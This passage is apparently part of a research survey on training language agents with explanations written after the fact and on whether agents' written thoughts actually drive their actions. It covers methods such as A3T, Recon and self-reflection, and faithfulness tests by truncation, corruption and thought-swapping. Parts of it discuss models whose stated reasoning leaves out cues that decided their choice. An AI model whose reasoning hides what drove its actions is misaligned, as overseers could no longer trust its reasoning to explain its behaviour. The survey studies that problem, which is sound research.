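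They also didn't try removing the same number of thoughts at random. Random omission worked well for the robots, and random intervals worked well for Paglieri and colleagues, so a student may only need to see a mix of steps with and without thoughts. If so, carefully choosing which thoughts to remove would matter less than having that mix.

In a more demanding test, researchers could use the finished RACE agent to score the teacher's trajectories again, delete all the thoughts it no longer needs, and train a new student on what remains. If the new student matched the old one, the deleted thoughts would have been unnecessary in training as well. If it did worse, the old student would have learned something from those thoughts that it could later use without writing them down.

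## Can a thought written after the action teach as well as one written before it?

A thought written after the action can teach an agent, but how much it teaches varies widely. Robots trained by Chen, Belkhale and colleagues did much better when their training included thoughts that other models had added to finished demonstrations. But in one experiment with language agents, adding explanations to expert actions nearly halved the success rate. The explainer's knowledge of the situation seems to matter more than when it wrote the explanation. The evidence on timing is thin, because none of the experiments below changes only whether the thought came first while keeping the actions and the writer the same.

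### Actions that come without reasons

Developers write post-hoc thoughts because many useful actions have no thoughts attached. People who demonstrate a task rarely write down why they clicked each button. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,571 recordings of people shopping on WebShop, which contain 15,464 actions but no reasons for them. Logs of customers' actions on real shopping sites also lack reasons, and *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model wrote the shopper's reasoning. An agent that explores by trying random actions has no reasons for them either.

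STaR's rationalisation step creates training examples from questions that the model never answers correctly on its own. Zelikman and colleagues marked the correct option in the prompt while the model wrote its rationale, then removed the mark from the training example, so that the model appeared to have reached the answer unaided. This step raised the share of CommonsenseQA questions covered by the training data from 70% to about 87%, and the score from 68.8% to 72.5%.

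That gain is about two standard errors on a test of 1,221 questions. It may have little to do with the quality of the rationales, since the step also added correct answers to the hardest questions in the training set. The outcome filter barely screens these rationales, because a model that is shown the answer can give it after any rationale.

### Explaining random actions

Yang and colleagues built a whole training method, A3T, around explanations of this kind. When their agent fails a training task, it tries again as follows:

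1. At each step, with probability one half, the program picks a random action instead of letting the agent choose.
2. ActRe, which is GPT-3.5 with a few worked examples in its prompt, reads the history and the random action and writes a reason for it.
3. The program places the reason before the action, executes the action and moves on to the next step.
4. If the attempt succeeds, the program keeps it for training.

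When the program chooses an action, ActRe uses GPT-3.5 to write a reason for it before the action is executed, so the reason can't draw on the result. At the other steps, the agent being trained, Mistral-7B, writes its own thought before choosing an action. A kept trajectory therefore contains both kinds of thought. In ALFWorld, the agent makes 40 such attempts at each failed task.

One of the worked examples in ActRe's prompt shows that a reason may have little to do with the choice it explains. The task is to find a spray bottle, and the action is to go to cabinet 1. The reason given is that the bottle is likely to be in one of several places, including four cabinets, and that the agent can check them one by one, starting with cabinet 1. With one digit changed, the same reason would justify going to cabinet 3 equally well.

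In a WebShop task from Yang and colleagues, the agent on its own bought the first search result and earned two thirds of the reward. With random actions mixed in, it opened the first item, went back, opened the ninth, went back, opened the first again, and then found a perfect match on the next page. Some of this behaviour is sophisticated, as they suggest, but the second visit to the first item achieved nothing, and the filter kept that step with the rest.

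In round 0, the student trained only on successful ReAct trajectories generated by a prompted GPT-3.5, which wrote its thoughts before acting. Later rounds added the explored trajectories.

| Round | ALFWorld, unseen games | WebShop, test tasks | ALFWorld training tasks with a success | WebShop training tasks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 45.4% | 82% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 94% | 49.0% | 99% | 61.1% |
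| 2 | 96% | 48.0% | 100% | 69.4% |
| 3 | 95% | 49.0% | 100% | 73.9% |

The rise from 86% to 96% on ALFWorld is nearly three standard errors. It came almost entirely from two types of task: cleaning an object (from 24 to 31 of 31 games solved) and placing two objects (from 8 to 14 of 17). The WebShop gain is only about one standard error.

None of the ablations tests the effect of the thoughts. Yang and colleagues varied the reward an attempt needed to enter the training set, the training objective and the base model, but never removed ActRe's explanations or replaced them with others. LM-BUTLER also scored 96% without any thoughts, which makes it hard to credit the explanations with the ALFWorld result.

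From round 1 onwards, the method also lowered the probability of the agent's failed attempts. In an ablation, Yang and colleagues instead used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the successful round-1 trajectories. Mistral's WebShop score was then 45.6%, practically the same as in round 0, even though its training set had more than tripled in size. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned in the same way on trajectories it had helped to explore, fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. So on WebShop there is no sign that imitating explained random actions helped, and the full method's small gain may have come from the penalty on failures. Yang and colleagues didn't run this comparison on ALFWorld.

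### Which thoughts would have led to the action?

A little probability theory helps to pin down what is unusual about a post-hoc thought. Let x be the situation and a the action. If the model thinks before it acts, its overall chance of taking the action is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r),$$

where the sum runs over every thought r it might write. Given that it took the action, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it had written a particular thought:

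$$p(r \mid x, a) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)}{p(a \mid x)}.$$

This is the posterior distribution over thoughts. A developer can sample from it by letting the model think and act many times and keeping only the runs that end in the wanted action. STaR's basic loop does this, with the correct answer as the wanted action. Asking a model to explain the action instead samples from a distribution q(r | x, a) that need not match the posterior.

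Suppose that an agent needs a knife and the action is to open drawer 1. To keep things simple, it only ever writes one of two thoughts:

| Thought | Chance of writing it | Chance that it then opens drawer 1 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁: "Search the kitchen for a knife." | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 50% |
| r₂: "Knives are usually in the top drawer, so look there." | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 50% |

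The agent opens the drawer 18% of the time, and in half of those cases it is just searching. But an explainer asked why the agent opened drawer 1 may give r₂ every time, because r₂ explains the choice far better than r₁ does. A reader of the resulting data would then think the agent had a theory about knives even when it was just searching.

Whether this makes worse training data is less obvious. Thoughts from the posterior have a neat property, which is that

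$$\nabla \log p(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid x, a)}\left[\nabla \log p(r, a \mid x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average gradient from fine-tuning on posterior thoughts followed by the action. The left-hand side is the gradient that makes the action more likely, whatever thought precedes it. So at the start of training, fine-tuning on posterior thoughts reinforces the thoughts that already lead the model to the action, in proportion to how often they do.

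An explainer's thoughts raise a lower bound on the same quantity:

$$\log p(a \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\left[\log p(r, a \mid x) - \log q(r \mid x, a)\right].$$

The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the posterior, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the explainer always offers r₂, the left side is log 0.18 and the right side is log 0.09, so the gap is log 2. Raising the bound can still make the action more likely, so the model can learn the action even from an unrepresentative explanation. But the choice of explanation affects the thinking that the model learns to write before the action.

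In the example, this could be an improvement. If knives are usually in the top drawer, an agent that learns to write r₂ will find them sooner than one that keeps writing r₁. If they aren't, the agent has learned a false belief from a lucky guess. The posterior describes the reasoning that would have led the model to the action, whether or not that reasoning is sound.

Brute force also takes a lot of compute. If the model opens the drawer in 18% of runs, it takes about 5.6 runs on average to get one thought that leads to that action. For a random action that the model would choose once in 10,000 runs, it takes 10,000 on average. Even then, for a human demonstration, this would produce thoughts that lead the model to do what the person did, rather than the person's own thoughts.

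### Recovering the action from the explanation

Zhu and colleagues offer a way to reject bad explanations with fewer resources. Their task is to predict what a particular person will say next in a conversation, so the actions are remarks by two Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. They illustrate the problem with someone who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order but would lead more naturally to water, whereas "I like orange juice" explains the choice.

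Recon tests for this difference. One model reads the conversation and the remark and writes four candidate explanations. A second model reads the conversation and one of these explanations, but not the remark, and writes what it expects the person to say. A judge model compares each reconstruction with the real remark, and Recon keeps the explanation that led to the closest match.

An explainer could cheat by putting the remark into the explanation, so the prompt forbids it to quote or allude to the remark. Zhu and colleagues also trained an explainer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the quality of the reconstruction. During this training, another judge checked whether the explanation contained the remark or a minor paraphrase of it. If it did, the explainer lost two points, while a perfect reconstruction earned one.

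This guard would be awkward to use on agents. The remarks average between about 16 and 200 words, depending on the speaker, so an explanation can convey the intention without revealing the wording. An action such as "open drawer 1" has no wording separate from its intention, and a sensible thought about it will often end by naming the drawer. A rule against naming the action would exclude good thoughts, but without that rule, "I will open drawer 1" would get a perfect score even though it explains nothing.

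Zhu and colleagues present Recon as a practical substitute for brute-force sampling, but the two methods differ. Recon scores an explanation by how well it leads to the action, which corresponds to p(a | x, r), and leaves out how likely anyone was to think it, p(r | x). In the knife example, Recon would always choose r₂. Weighting each candidate by p(r | x) p(a | x, r) / q(r | x, a) would restore the missing factor, but it cannot recover r₁ if the explainer never writes it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the explanation matches the person's real reasoning.

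In the evaluation, a model read eight of the person's past remarks, each with its explanation, and predicted a new remark. No student model was trained on the explanations. When Qwen3-8B made the predictions, the judge model preferred those made with Recon's explanations to those made with unselected explanations in 54.7% of the cases where it chose a winner. The same judge model had selected Recon's explanations. With a judge from another company's model family, the figure fell to 52.1% (95% confidence interval 50.4 to 53.9%). Two human raters compared 100 pairs of predictions by GPT-5-mini and gave Recon a win rate of 60.7%. Recon's advantage is probably real but small.

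The Supreme Court results suggest that unselected post-hoc explanations helped very little. Recon beat them 61.3% of the time and beat having no explanations 62.7% of the time. If unselected explanations had been much better than none, the second figure should have been clearly higher than the first.

An appendix to *Recon* comes closest to directly comparing thoughts written before and after an action. Real people don't supply their original reasoning, so Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play the podcast hosts, reasoning before it spoke. Qwen3-8B then predicted GPT-5-mini's remarks, using examples that contained either GPT-5-mini's original reasoning or explanations Qwen3-8B had written afterwards. The predictions made with the original reasoning won 56.4% of 307 comparisons. But GPT-5-mini is also the stronger writer, so a fair test would have it write the explanations too, without access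 to its earlier reasoning.

### Explanations based on trying the alternatives

An explainer that sees only the situation and the action has to guess why the action was good. Zhang and colleagues also show it the outcomes of that action and of some alternatives. At each step of an expert trajectory, the model they are training proposes a few other actions, usually up to three. The program tries each of these and the expert's action, and records what happens. The same model then reads all the outcomes and writes a monologue about why the expert's action is the best choice. The model then trains on the monologue followed by the expert's action, alongside the original expert steps.

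The student model writes its own thoughts about expert actions, an approach Zhang and colleagues call self-reflection. The expert trajectories in ALFWorld are optimal solutions that come with the environment, and those in WebShop are the human recordings. Zhang and colleagues tested self-reflection with Llama-3.1-8B against several other ways of using the same expert data.

| What the model trains on besides expert actions | WebShop | ALFWorld |
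|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation) | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| STaR-style reasons for the expert action, with no alternatives | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Reflections that compare the outcomes of the alternatives | 58.2% | 85.2% |
| Predictions of what each action leads to, with no reflections | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| The alternatives as actions to avoid (DPO), with no reflections | 53.1% | 82.8% |

The STaR-style reasons sharply reduced performance on WebShop. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reasons that were not grounded in the environment and may have contained invented facts. This is plausible, since the model could solve none of the WebShop tasks before training and had little basis for judging a shopper's choices. The two sets of thoughts may also have differed in other ways, because Zhang and colleagues used only demonstrations of fewer than 15 steps for the WebShop reflections, which removed some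 of the worst demonstrations. The ALFWorld scores are consistent with a test of 128 games. At that size, the STaR-style agent scored about one standard error below imitation and about two below self-reflection.

The model in the fourth row did just as well without training on any reflections. It first learned to predict what the environment would do after each action, then learned to imitate the expert. In these two environments, the benefit seems to have come from information about what the alternative actions lead to, and writing that information up as a thought added nothing measurable.

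The thoughts may matter more in other environments. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on eight benchmarks, and reflections and predictions each beat imitation in all 24 cases. On TravelPlanner, where the agent must write an itinerary that satisfies many constraints, reflections added 13 to 15 points to the score and predictions added 6 to 9. With Llama-3.1-8B in ScienceWorld, reflections raised the score from 54.7% to 68.0%, while predictions raised it only to 57.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reflections help most when agents fail because of faulty reasoning rather than ignorance of how the environment behaves.

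The advantage over imitation also persisted after reinforcement learning. Agents trained from the reflection-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.5% on ALFWorld and 89.8% on WebShop, compared with 93.8% and 80.5% for agents trained from the imitation-trained model. Agents trained from the model that had learned to predict outcomes again did about as well as those trained from the reflection model.

Reflections can include the result of an action the agent hasn't taken yet. In an example from a customer-service benchmark, a customer gives her name and postcode, and the expert looks up her account. One reason given for this command is that it "has produced a valid user ID outcome", and the reflection includes the ID. But in the training example the reflection comes before the command, when the agent can't know the ID. Fine-tuning on this text makes the model more likely to report a result it hasn't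 seen, much like the invented memory of a knife on countertop 2.

In a milder case from ALFWorld, the agent has just arrived at a desk and states in its reflection that examining the desk or the drawers doesn't reveal anything new. This is true, and the program found it out by trying both, but the agent in the trajectory has tried neither and couldn't have known it. A student that trains on many such claims might learn to predict the consequences of its actions, which would explain why the reflections worked about as well as explicit predictions. Or it might learn to state consequences confidently whether or not it can predict them. A developer could look for the worst cases by having a model flag every claim in a thought that the earlier history doesn't support.

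Zhang and colleagues found that reflections worked best with about two to four alternative actions. With many more, the alternatives sometimes include one that would also have succeeded, and the model then has to argue against a good action.

### Learning to choose without a reference reason

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, avoid writing explanations. They pair each expert action with an alternative that the untrained model proposed, and show the model both in random order. The model reasons about them and picks one. It gets a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0.1 for a valid but different action (except in WebShop), and loses 0.5 if it doesn't mark its choice with the required tags. The model trains on these rewards with GRPO, and none of them depends on the content of its reasoning.

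The model here writes its thought before choosing, although the prompt already shows the expert's action alongside an alternative. This makes brute-force sampling practical, because a model that guesses will pick the expert's action half of the time instead of once in thousands of runs. But empty reasoning will also precede the right choice half of the time. GRPO limits the harm by scoring each response against others to the same prompt. If a style of reasoning has no effect on the choice, it will precede right and wrong choices equally often, and GRPO will on average neither strengthen nor weaken it.

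After this critical training (ACT), the model learns to imitate the expert's actions, and in some runs it also goes through reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The finished agent acts without a list of candidates. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared ACT with imitation alone and with their own implementation of self-reflection from *Early Experience*. The ScienceWorld figures are average scores out of 100, and the others are success rates.

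| Student | Environment | Imitation | Self-reflection | ACT, then imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, unseen | 79.9 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | WebShop | 28.0 | 30.9 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld | 21.9 | 22.8 | 32.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | ALFWorld, unseen | 57.0 | 35.3 | 67.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | WebShop | 12.9 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | ScienceWorld | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

Self-reflection did little for Qwen3-8B and lowered Olmo-3-7B's score by more than 20 points on ALFWorld, where Zhang and colleagues had found gains for every model they tried. It isn't clear why. Olmo was probably not too weak to write useful reflections, since it solved about 11% of the unseen games when prompted, and reflections helped Llama-3.2-3B, which solved only 5.5% when Zhang and colleagues prompted it. The results may differ because the two teams used different expert trajectories and different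 amounts of them, or because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. At the least, the benefit of reflections is less dependable than the original 24 gains suggest.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested whether ACT's reasoning mattered. They changed the first stage but kept the same pairs of actions, then trained every version of Qwen3-8B with imitation and reinforcement learning.

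| First stage | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Choose after reasoning (ACT) | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |
| Choose without reasoning | 94.5 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tune on the correct choice | 94.8 | 92.8 | 37.7 | 30.1 |
| DPO on the two actions | 93.6 | 90.1 | 41.4 | 33.6 |

In WebShop and ScienceWorld, choosing without reasoning was no better than skipping the first stage, so the reasoning seems to have been necessary for ACT to work. But DPO, with no thoughts in its first stage, came within about 1.5 points of ACT in both. With 500 test episodes in WebShop and 149 in ScienceWorld, gaps this small could easily be chance. As with the reflections, most of the gain may come from contrasting good actions with bad ones, and reasoning may be one of several ways to get the model to learn from that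 contrast.

A side effect of training gives clearer evidence in favour of thoughts. After training only on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B was tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Its score fell from 51.5% to 44.6% after it imitated bare actions, but was 51.9% after self-reflection and 53.4% after the ACT stage alone. So even post-hoc thoughts that hardly improved the agent may have protected its existing ability to reason. The test is too small to be sure, but the result fits the suspicion that action-only training can damage models that already reason well.

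### What a post-hoc origin implies about the trained agent

"Post-hoc" describes how the training data was made, and an agent trained on that data may still write its own thoughts before acting. In almost all of these experiments, the explanation comes before the action in the training text, so the trained agent writes its thought first. The thought is then part of the agent's input when it acts and can change what it does. The original thought had no such influence, but this makes no difference to the trained agent because the training text doesn't show how it was produced.

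In some cases, post-hoc data may even teach a model to rely on its thoughts. When A3T picks an action at random, the history is of very little use for predicting it, but ActRe's explanation often names it. The model can then reduce the loss on the action, −log p(a | h, r), much more easily by using the thought than by using the history. FRODO's counterfactual loss is designed to encourage a similar reliance. A3T's outcome filter weakens the effect, since actions in successful trajectories are more predictable than random ones, but some of it should remain.

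Expert demonstrations probably give a student less reason to use its thoughts when choosing actions. When the history is enough to predict the expert's next action, as it usually is in ALFWorld, a student can learn the actions directly and learn to write plausible explanations as a separate skill. This would be true even if the expert had written its thoughts before acting. A student trained on thoughts written before the actions can therefore end up not using its own thoughts to choose actions, while a student trained on explanations invented afterwards can end up using them.

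If the explanations in the training text came after the actions, the order that worked best for Wadhwa and colleagues' small models, the trained agent would write each thought too late to influence the action it explained. This would be true even if someone had reasoned carefully before choosing the actions in the training data.

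## Do agents act on the thoughts they write?

Agents often act on the thoughts they write. In several experiments, researchers gave an agent a thought written for a different situation, and the agent usually acted on it, even when it contradicted the agent's own history. But most of those agents were general-purpose models that had not been fine-tuned on their own trajectories, and Liu and colleagues found that the agents they followed became harder to sway during training. A plausible explanation is that agents depend most on their thoughts when they can't yet choose the action without them.

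### Three tests of faithfulness

Researchers can't directly observe what determined an action, so they test faithfulness in narrower ways.

Suppose a shopping agent has to buy a red kettle for under £30. The page lists three kettles, and the second has a "bestseller" badge. The agent writes "The second kettle is red and costs £24, so I will open it", and opens the second kettle. The thought and the action agree, so the step passes a test of thought-action consistency.

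An experimenter rewrites the thought to recommend the third kettle, which is also red and costs £26, but the agent still opens the second one. The step therefore fails a test of causal dependence, because changing the thought does not change the action.

A test of completeness checks whether the thought mentions everything that influenced the choice. The experimenter moves the badge to the third kettle and lets the agent write a new thought. The agent now writes about the third kettle's colour and price, and opens that one. The badge decided the choice both times, but neither thought mentioned it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports similar omissions in question answering, where models followed misleading cues in the prompt without mentioning them.

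An agent can act entirely on its thoughts and still leave things out of them. The badge might lead it to write a thought favouring the second kettle, and it then does what the thought recommends. A developer who read the thought could predict the action but wouldn't learn about the badge.

It is easier to check the reasons a thought gives than to find the ones it omits, because the experimenter has to guess what was left out. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test that changes the factors the reasoning called decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. For example, if the thought gave price as the reason for opening the second kettle, but the agent still opens it when the price is changed to £40, then price didn't matter in the way the thought claimed.

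*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which the information relevant to an answer should pass from the prompt into the reasoning, and from there to the answer. Taken to its limit, for an agent with history h, thought r and action a, this would mean that

$$p(a \mid h, r) = p(a \mid r).$$

Once the thought is fixed, changing the history would not change the action. Few agents could fully meet this standard, because they need the history for details such as the exact name of a button. But an agent can meet it for a single fact, such as the price of the kettle.

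### What tampering with a thought can show

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers to questions depend on the reasoning it writes first. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler. Researchers have since adapted these interventions to agents, and some also replace an agent's thought with one from another situation.

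| Intervention | If the action changes | If the action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate: cut the thought off and force an action | The missing part may have mattered | The agent had already settled on the action, or never needed the thought |
| Corrupt: change a claim in the thought | The claim mattered | The agent ignored the claim, noticed the mistake or relied on another part of the thought |
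| Swap: insert a thought from another situation | The content of a thought can steer the action | The agent relied on its history, or both thoughts recommend the same action |
| Filler: replace the thought with meaningless text | The content mattered, or the filler disrupted the agent | Extra tokens were enough, or the agent didn't need the thought |

Experimenters who only remove text may wrongly conclude that an agent uses its content. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested web agents that receive condensed summaries of past experience, which are memory text rather than thoughts. Removing the summaries lowered success on all four groups of tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or filler made almost no difference.

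*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) describes a similar problem. Its agent, Qwen3-8B, reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. At moments when it should have stayed silent, it spoke 98.9% of the time without reasoning and 23.2% of the time when it reasoned first. Switching the reasoning off reverses most of the agent's decisions to stay silent, whatever the reasoning contained. This may only show that the model behaves differently in its two modes, rather than that its decisions depend strongly on the thought.

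### The file-lock experiment

The most thorough test on a language agent is in *Computation, Not Memory*, by Pedram Mouseli and Massieh Moayedi. The agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It has to archive every unlocked log without touching a locked one, and leave the report locked at the end. The first observation shows which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock of a random file. The job announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked.

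The agent can always work out the current locks by combining the opening list with the later events. Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model can use the same weights to write a thought before each command or to answer directly. They didn't fine-tune either model, and each wrote its own thoughts.

The agent broke the rule when it tried to move or delete a locked file. The percentages here are shares of all its attempts to move or delete a file that was still in the log folder. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 1.4 to 2.3% of attempts, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the context, compared with 22.8% without reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B broke it in 3.4 to 4.8% of attempts with reasoning and 15.2% without.

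A thought could help at the moment of acting, or it could serve as a note for later steps. If V is the rate of violations, the two benefits are

$$\Delta_{gen} = V(\text{direct, thoughts deleted}) - V(\text{reasoning, thoughts deleted}),$$

$$\Delta_{ret} = V(\text{reasoning, thoughts deleted}) - V(\text{reasoning, thoughts kept}).$$

For Qwen3-8B, generating a thought improved performance by 20.9 percentage points, while keeping earlier thoughts improved it by 0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero. Keeping earlier thoughts helped more in longer episodes. Over sixteen turns with seven lock changes, it reduced violations from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the agent reasoned at every step.

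Earlier thoughts also helped an agent that didn't reason at the current step. In 400 saved decisions, Qwen3.5-9B committed 39 violations without them and 5 with them. But part of the drop came from the agent doing less. With earlier thoughts but no current one, it made only 24 safe moves of log files, compared with 67 for the agent that reasoned afresh.

An agent's old notes can mislead it when they become outdated. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 cases in which an earlier reply correctly called a file unlocked and the background job then locked it. Without reasoning at the current step, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when it had the note and in 10 when it didn't. With reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases when it had the note, all involving files whose lock had already changed earlier in the episode. In a rerun, numbering the announcements so that the agent could tell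 the events apart reduced the errors from 26 to 13.

### Which part of the thought matters?

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the benefit came from the content of the thought by taking 400 saved prompts for each model and placing different text before the command. The table below gives violations as a share of attempts. These rates are higher than in the full episodes because the prompts and sampling method differed.

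| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the thought had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| A thought from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own thought | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

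Filler didn't help. The accurate table helped much less than the model's own thought, and the agents often moved a file that the table listed as locked. Besides knowing which files were locked, the agent had to work out what that meant for its next command, and it seems to have done this in the thought.

The swaps are stronger evidence because the inserted thought fitted the agent's situation in every respect but one. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file started out locked, had the model write a thought for each, and exchanged the thoughts. In 114 pairs where the lock never changed, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 pairs and the locked file in none. When the agent with the locked file received the thought written for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. With the thought held fixed, changing the history affected whether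 the model moved the file in at most two pairs. So for this one fact, the strict standard p(a | h, r) = p(a | r) nearly held.

A corruption test on the same agents seems to suggest the opposite. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the thought's statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair, probably because the agent followed the plan that remained at the end of the thought. The model may well have based that plan on the original statements. Editing a finished thought can't test this, because the model doesn't draw a new conclusion from the altered statements.

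Swapping thoughts had less effect on Qwen3.5-9B when the lock had changed once before the decision. Its own thoughts cut moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 in 303 pairs, and swapping them raised the number only to 12. The model may still have followed the swapped thoughts, because swapping can't change the action if both thoughts in a pair recommend checking the file. The same model often checked the file before acting in the experiment with outdated notes.

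### Stated decisions and the reasoning behind them

An agent can carry out a plan that it reached by bad reasoning. In the single-author preprint *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) therefore measured how models reach a decision separately from whether they act on it, using Texas Hold'em poker. Language models with no extra training played against copies of themselves, and some wrote their decision on a labelled line before giving the action.

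The decision and the action disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang ignored the label and used a crude text parser to find the decision in the reasoning, the apparent disagreement was 26.4% for Claude and 22.0% for Gemini. The parser took the last phrase that looked like a decision, so it went wrong when a model considered one action and chose another. (DeepSeek-Reasoner keeps its reasoning in a separate field, which left the parser almost nothing to read.)

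The low figures suggest that agents' actions are consistent with their written thoughts, but they are weak evidence about whether the thoughts cause the actions. To pass, a model only has to repeat a word it has just written, which it could do even if it had chosen the action before it began to reason.

The gap between the reasoning and the decision was larger. Wang had Claude write its chance of winning a poker hand (its equity), the share of the final pot it would have to pay to stay in (its pot odds), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Claude gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, restated the rule correctly, and then called when it should have raised under the rule. It explained that its hand was marginal against several opponents.

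Claude's choice differed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and 653 of these had all the information needed to classify them. Of those 653, Claude's estimate of equity was far off in 37.8%, the case was borderline in 28.8%, and Claude broke its own stated rule in 33.4% (218 decisions). Claude therefore broke its rule in about 11% of all decisions, many times the rate at which it departed from a decision it had stated. In all but one of the 218, it was more cautious than the rule required.

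When Claude was told to apply the rule mechanically, these departures fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. So in many cases Claude could evidently follow the rule but gave more weight to another consideration. The pattern varies between models, since rule-breaking made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors.

Wang points out that this comparison only checks the decision against the agent's own statement, so the rule doesn't have to be good poker strategy. The comparison does assume that the agent accepted the rule. Raising whenever equity is 5 points above the pot odds is crude, and a sensible player might call with a middling hand. Claude may have written the rule because the prompt asked for one, then decided on other grounds. If so, the rule doesn't faithfully explain the decision, even though the decision predicts the action almost perfectly.

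### When does the agent settle on an action?

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how an agent's decisions form. The agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves. It wrote its own thoughts, and the researchers didn't fine-tune it.

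They cut its thoughts off at many points and forced it to choose a direction. Over the first tenth of a thought, it gave the action it would eventually take an average probability of 0.35, slightly above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four directions. Over the final quarter, the average was 0.92. Its preferred action changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the thought. So the first half of the thought appears to have contributed to the decision, and much of the second half left it unchanged.

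The text gave little sign of when the forced choice settled. In the 753 decisions where the agent wrote an identifiable commitment to an action, the forced choice had almost always settled before the agent wrote it, by a median of 523 tokens.

Okcu and colleagues also combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of a thought from another. The agent gave the thought's original action a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the prompt's original action only 0.13 to 0.17. The first 10% of the thought had about the same effect as the first 90%. This is hard to reconcile with the slow start in the agent's own decisions, unless the transplanted thoughts came from unusually clear-cut cases.

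The "belief-action gap" in the paper's title is an attempt to measure whether the agent uses what it knows. Okcu and colleagues trained classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activations where it thinks it is. They also inferred from its choices how much it values each position. If q(s) is the estimated belief that the agent is in state s, and g(s, a) the value of where action a leads from there, the gap is

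$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(s, a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(s, a)].$$

For example, suppose the probes assign a probability of 0.8 to the agent being in one cell and 0.2 to it being in another. Moving up is worth 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, and moving left is worth 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Moving up then has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

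The average gap was 0.467 when the agent acted without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned. The probes became less accurate after the agent reasoned, so clearer information about the agent's position doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Similarly, the file-lock agents had an accurate table and still broke the rule.

But the measure depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 29.2% of the agent's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. A poor model of what the agent wants will make its actions look inconsistent, so part of the fall may come from the value model fitting better after reasoning. The forced choices and transplanted thoughts are better evidence, since they don't rely on inferred beliefs or values.

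### Training driving models to be consistent

If an agent's actions can differ from the thoughts it writes, developers might train the two to agree. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* with a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Before planning each path, the model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre and names it.

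They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A model is mechanistically faithful if its actions pass through these steps, so that replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" produces a right turn and the image can't override it. This is the strict form of causal dependence. Behavioural faithfulness is a broader version of thought-action consistency, which a reader can judge from the text and the path alone by checking whether each part fits with the others.

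Mechanistic faithfulness is impractical to train for directly, because testing it means intervening on the thoughts. Foutter and colleagues therefore trained for behavioural faithfulness. They checked five links: image to description, description to justification, justification to manoeuvre, manoeuvre to path, and justification to path. They included the last because a path can match the named manoeuvre without fitting the reason given for it.

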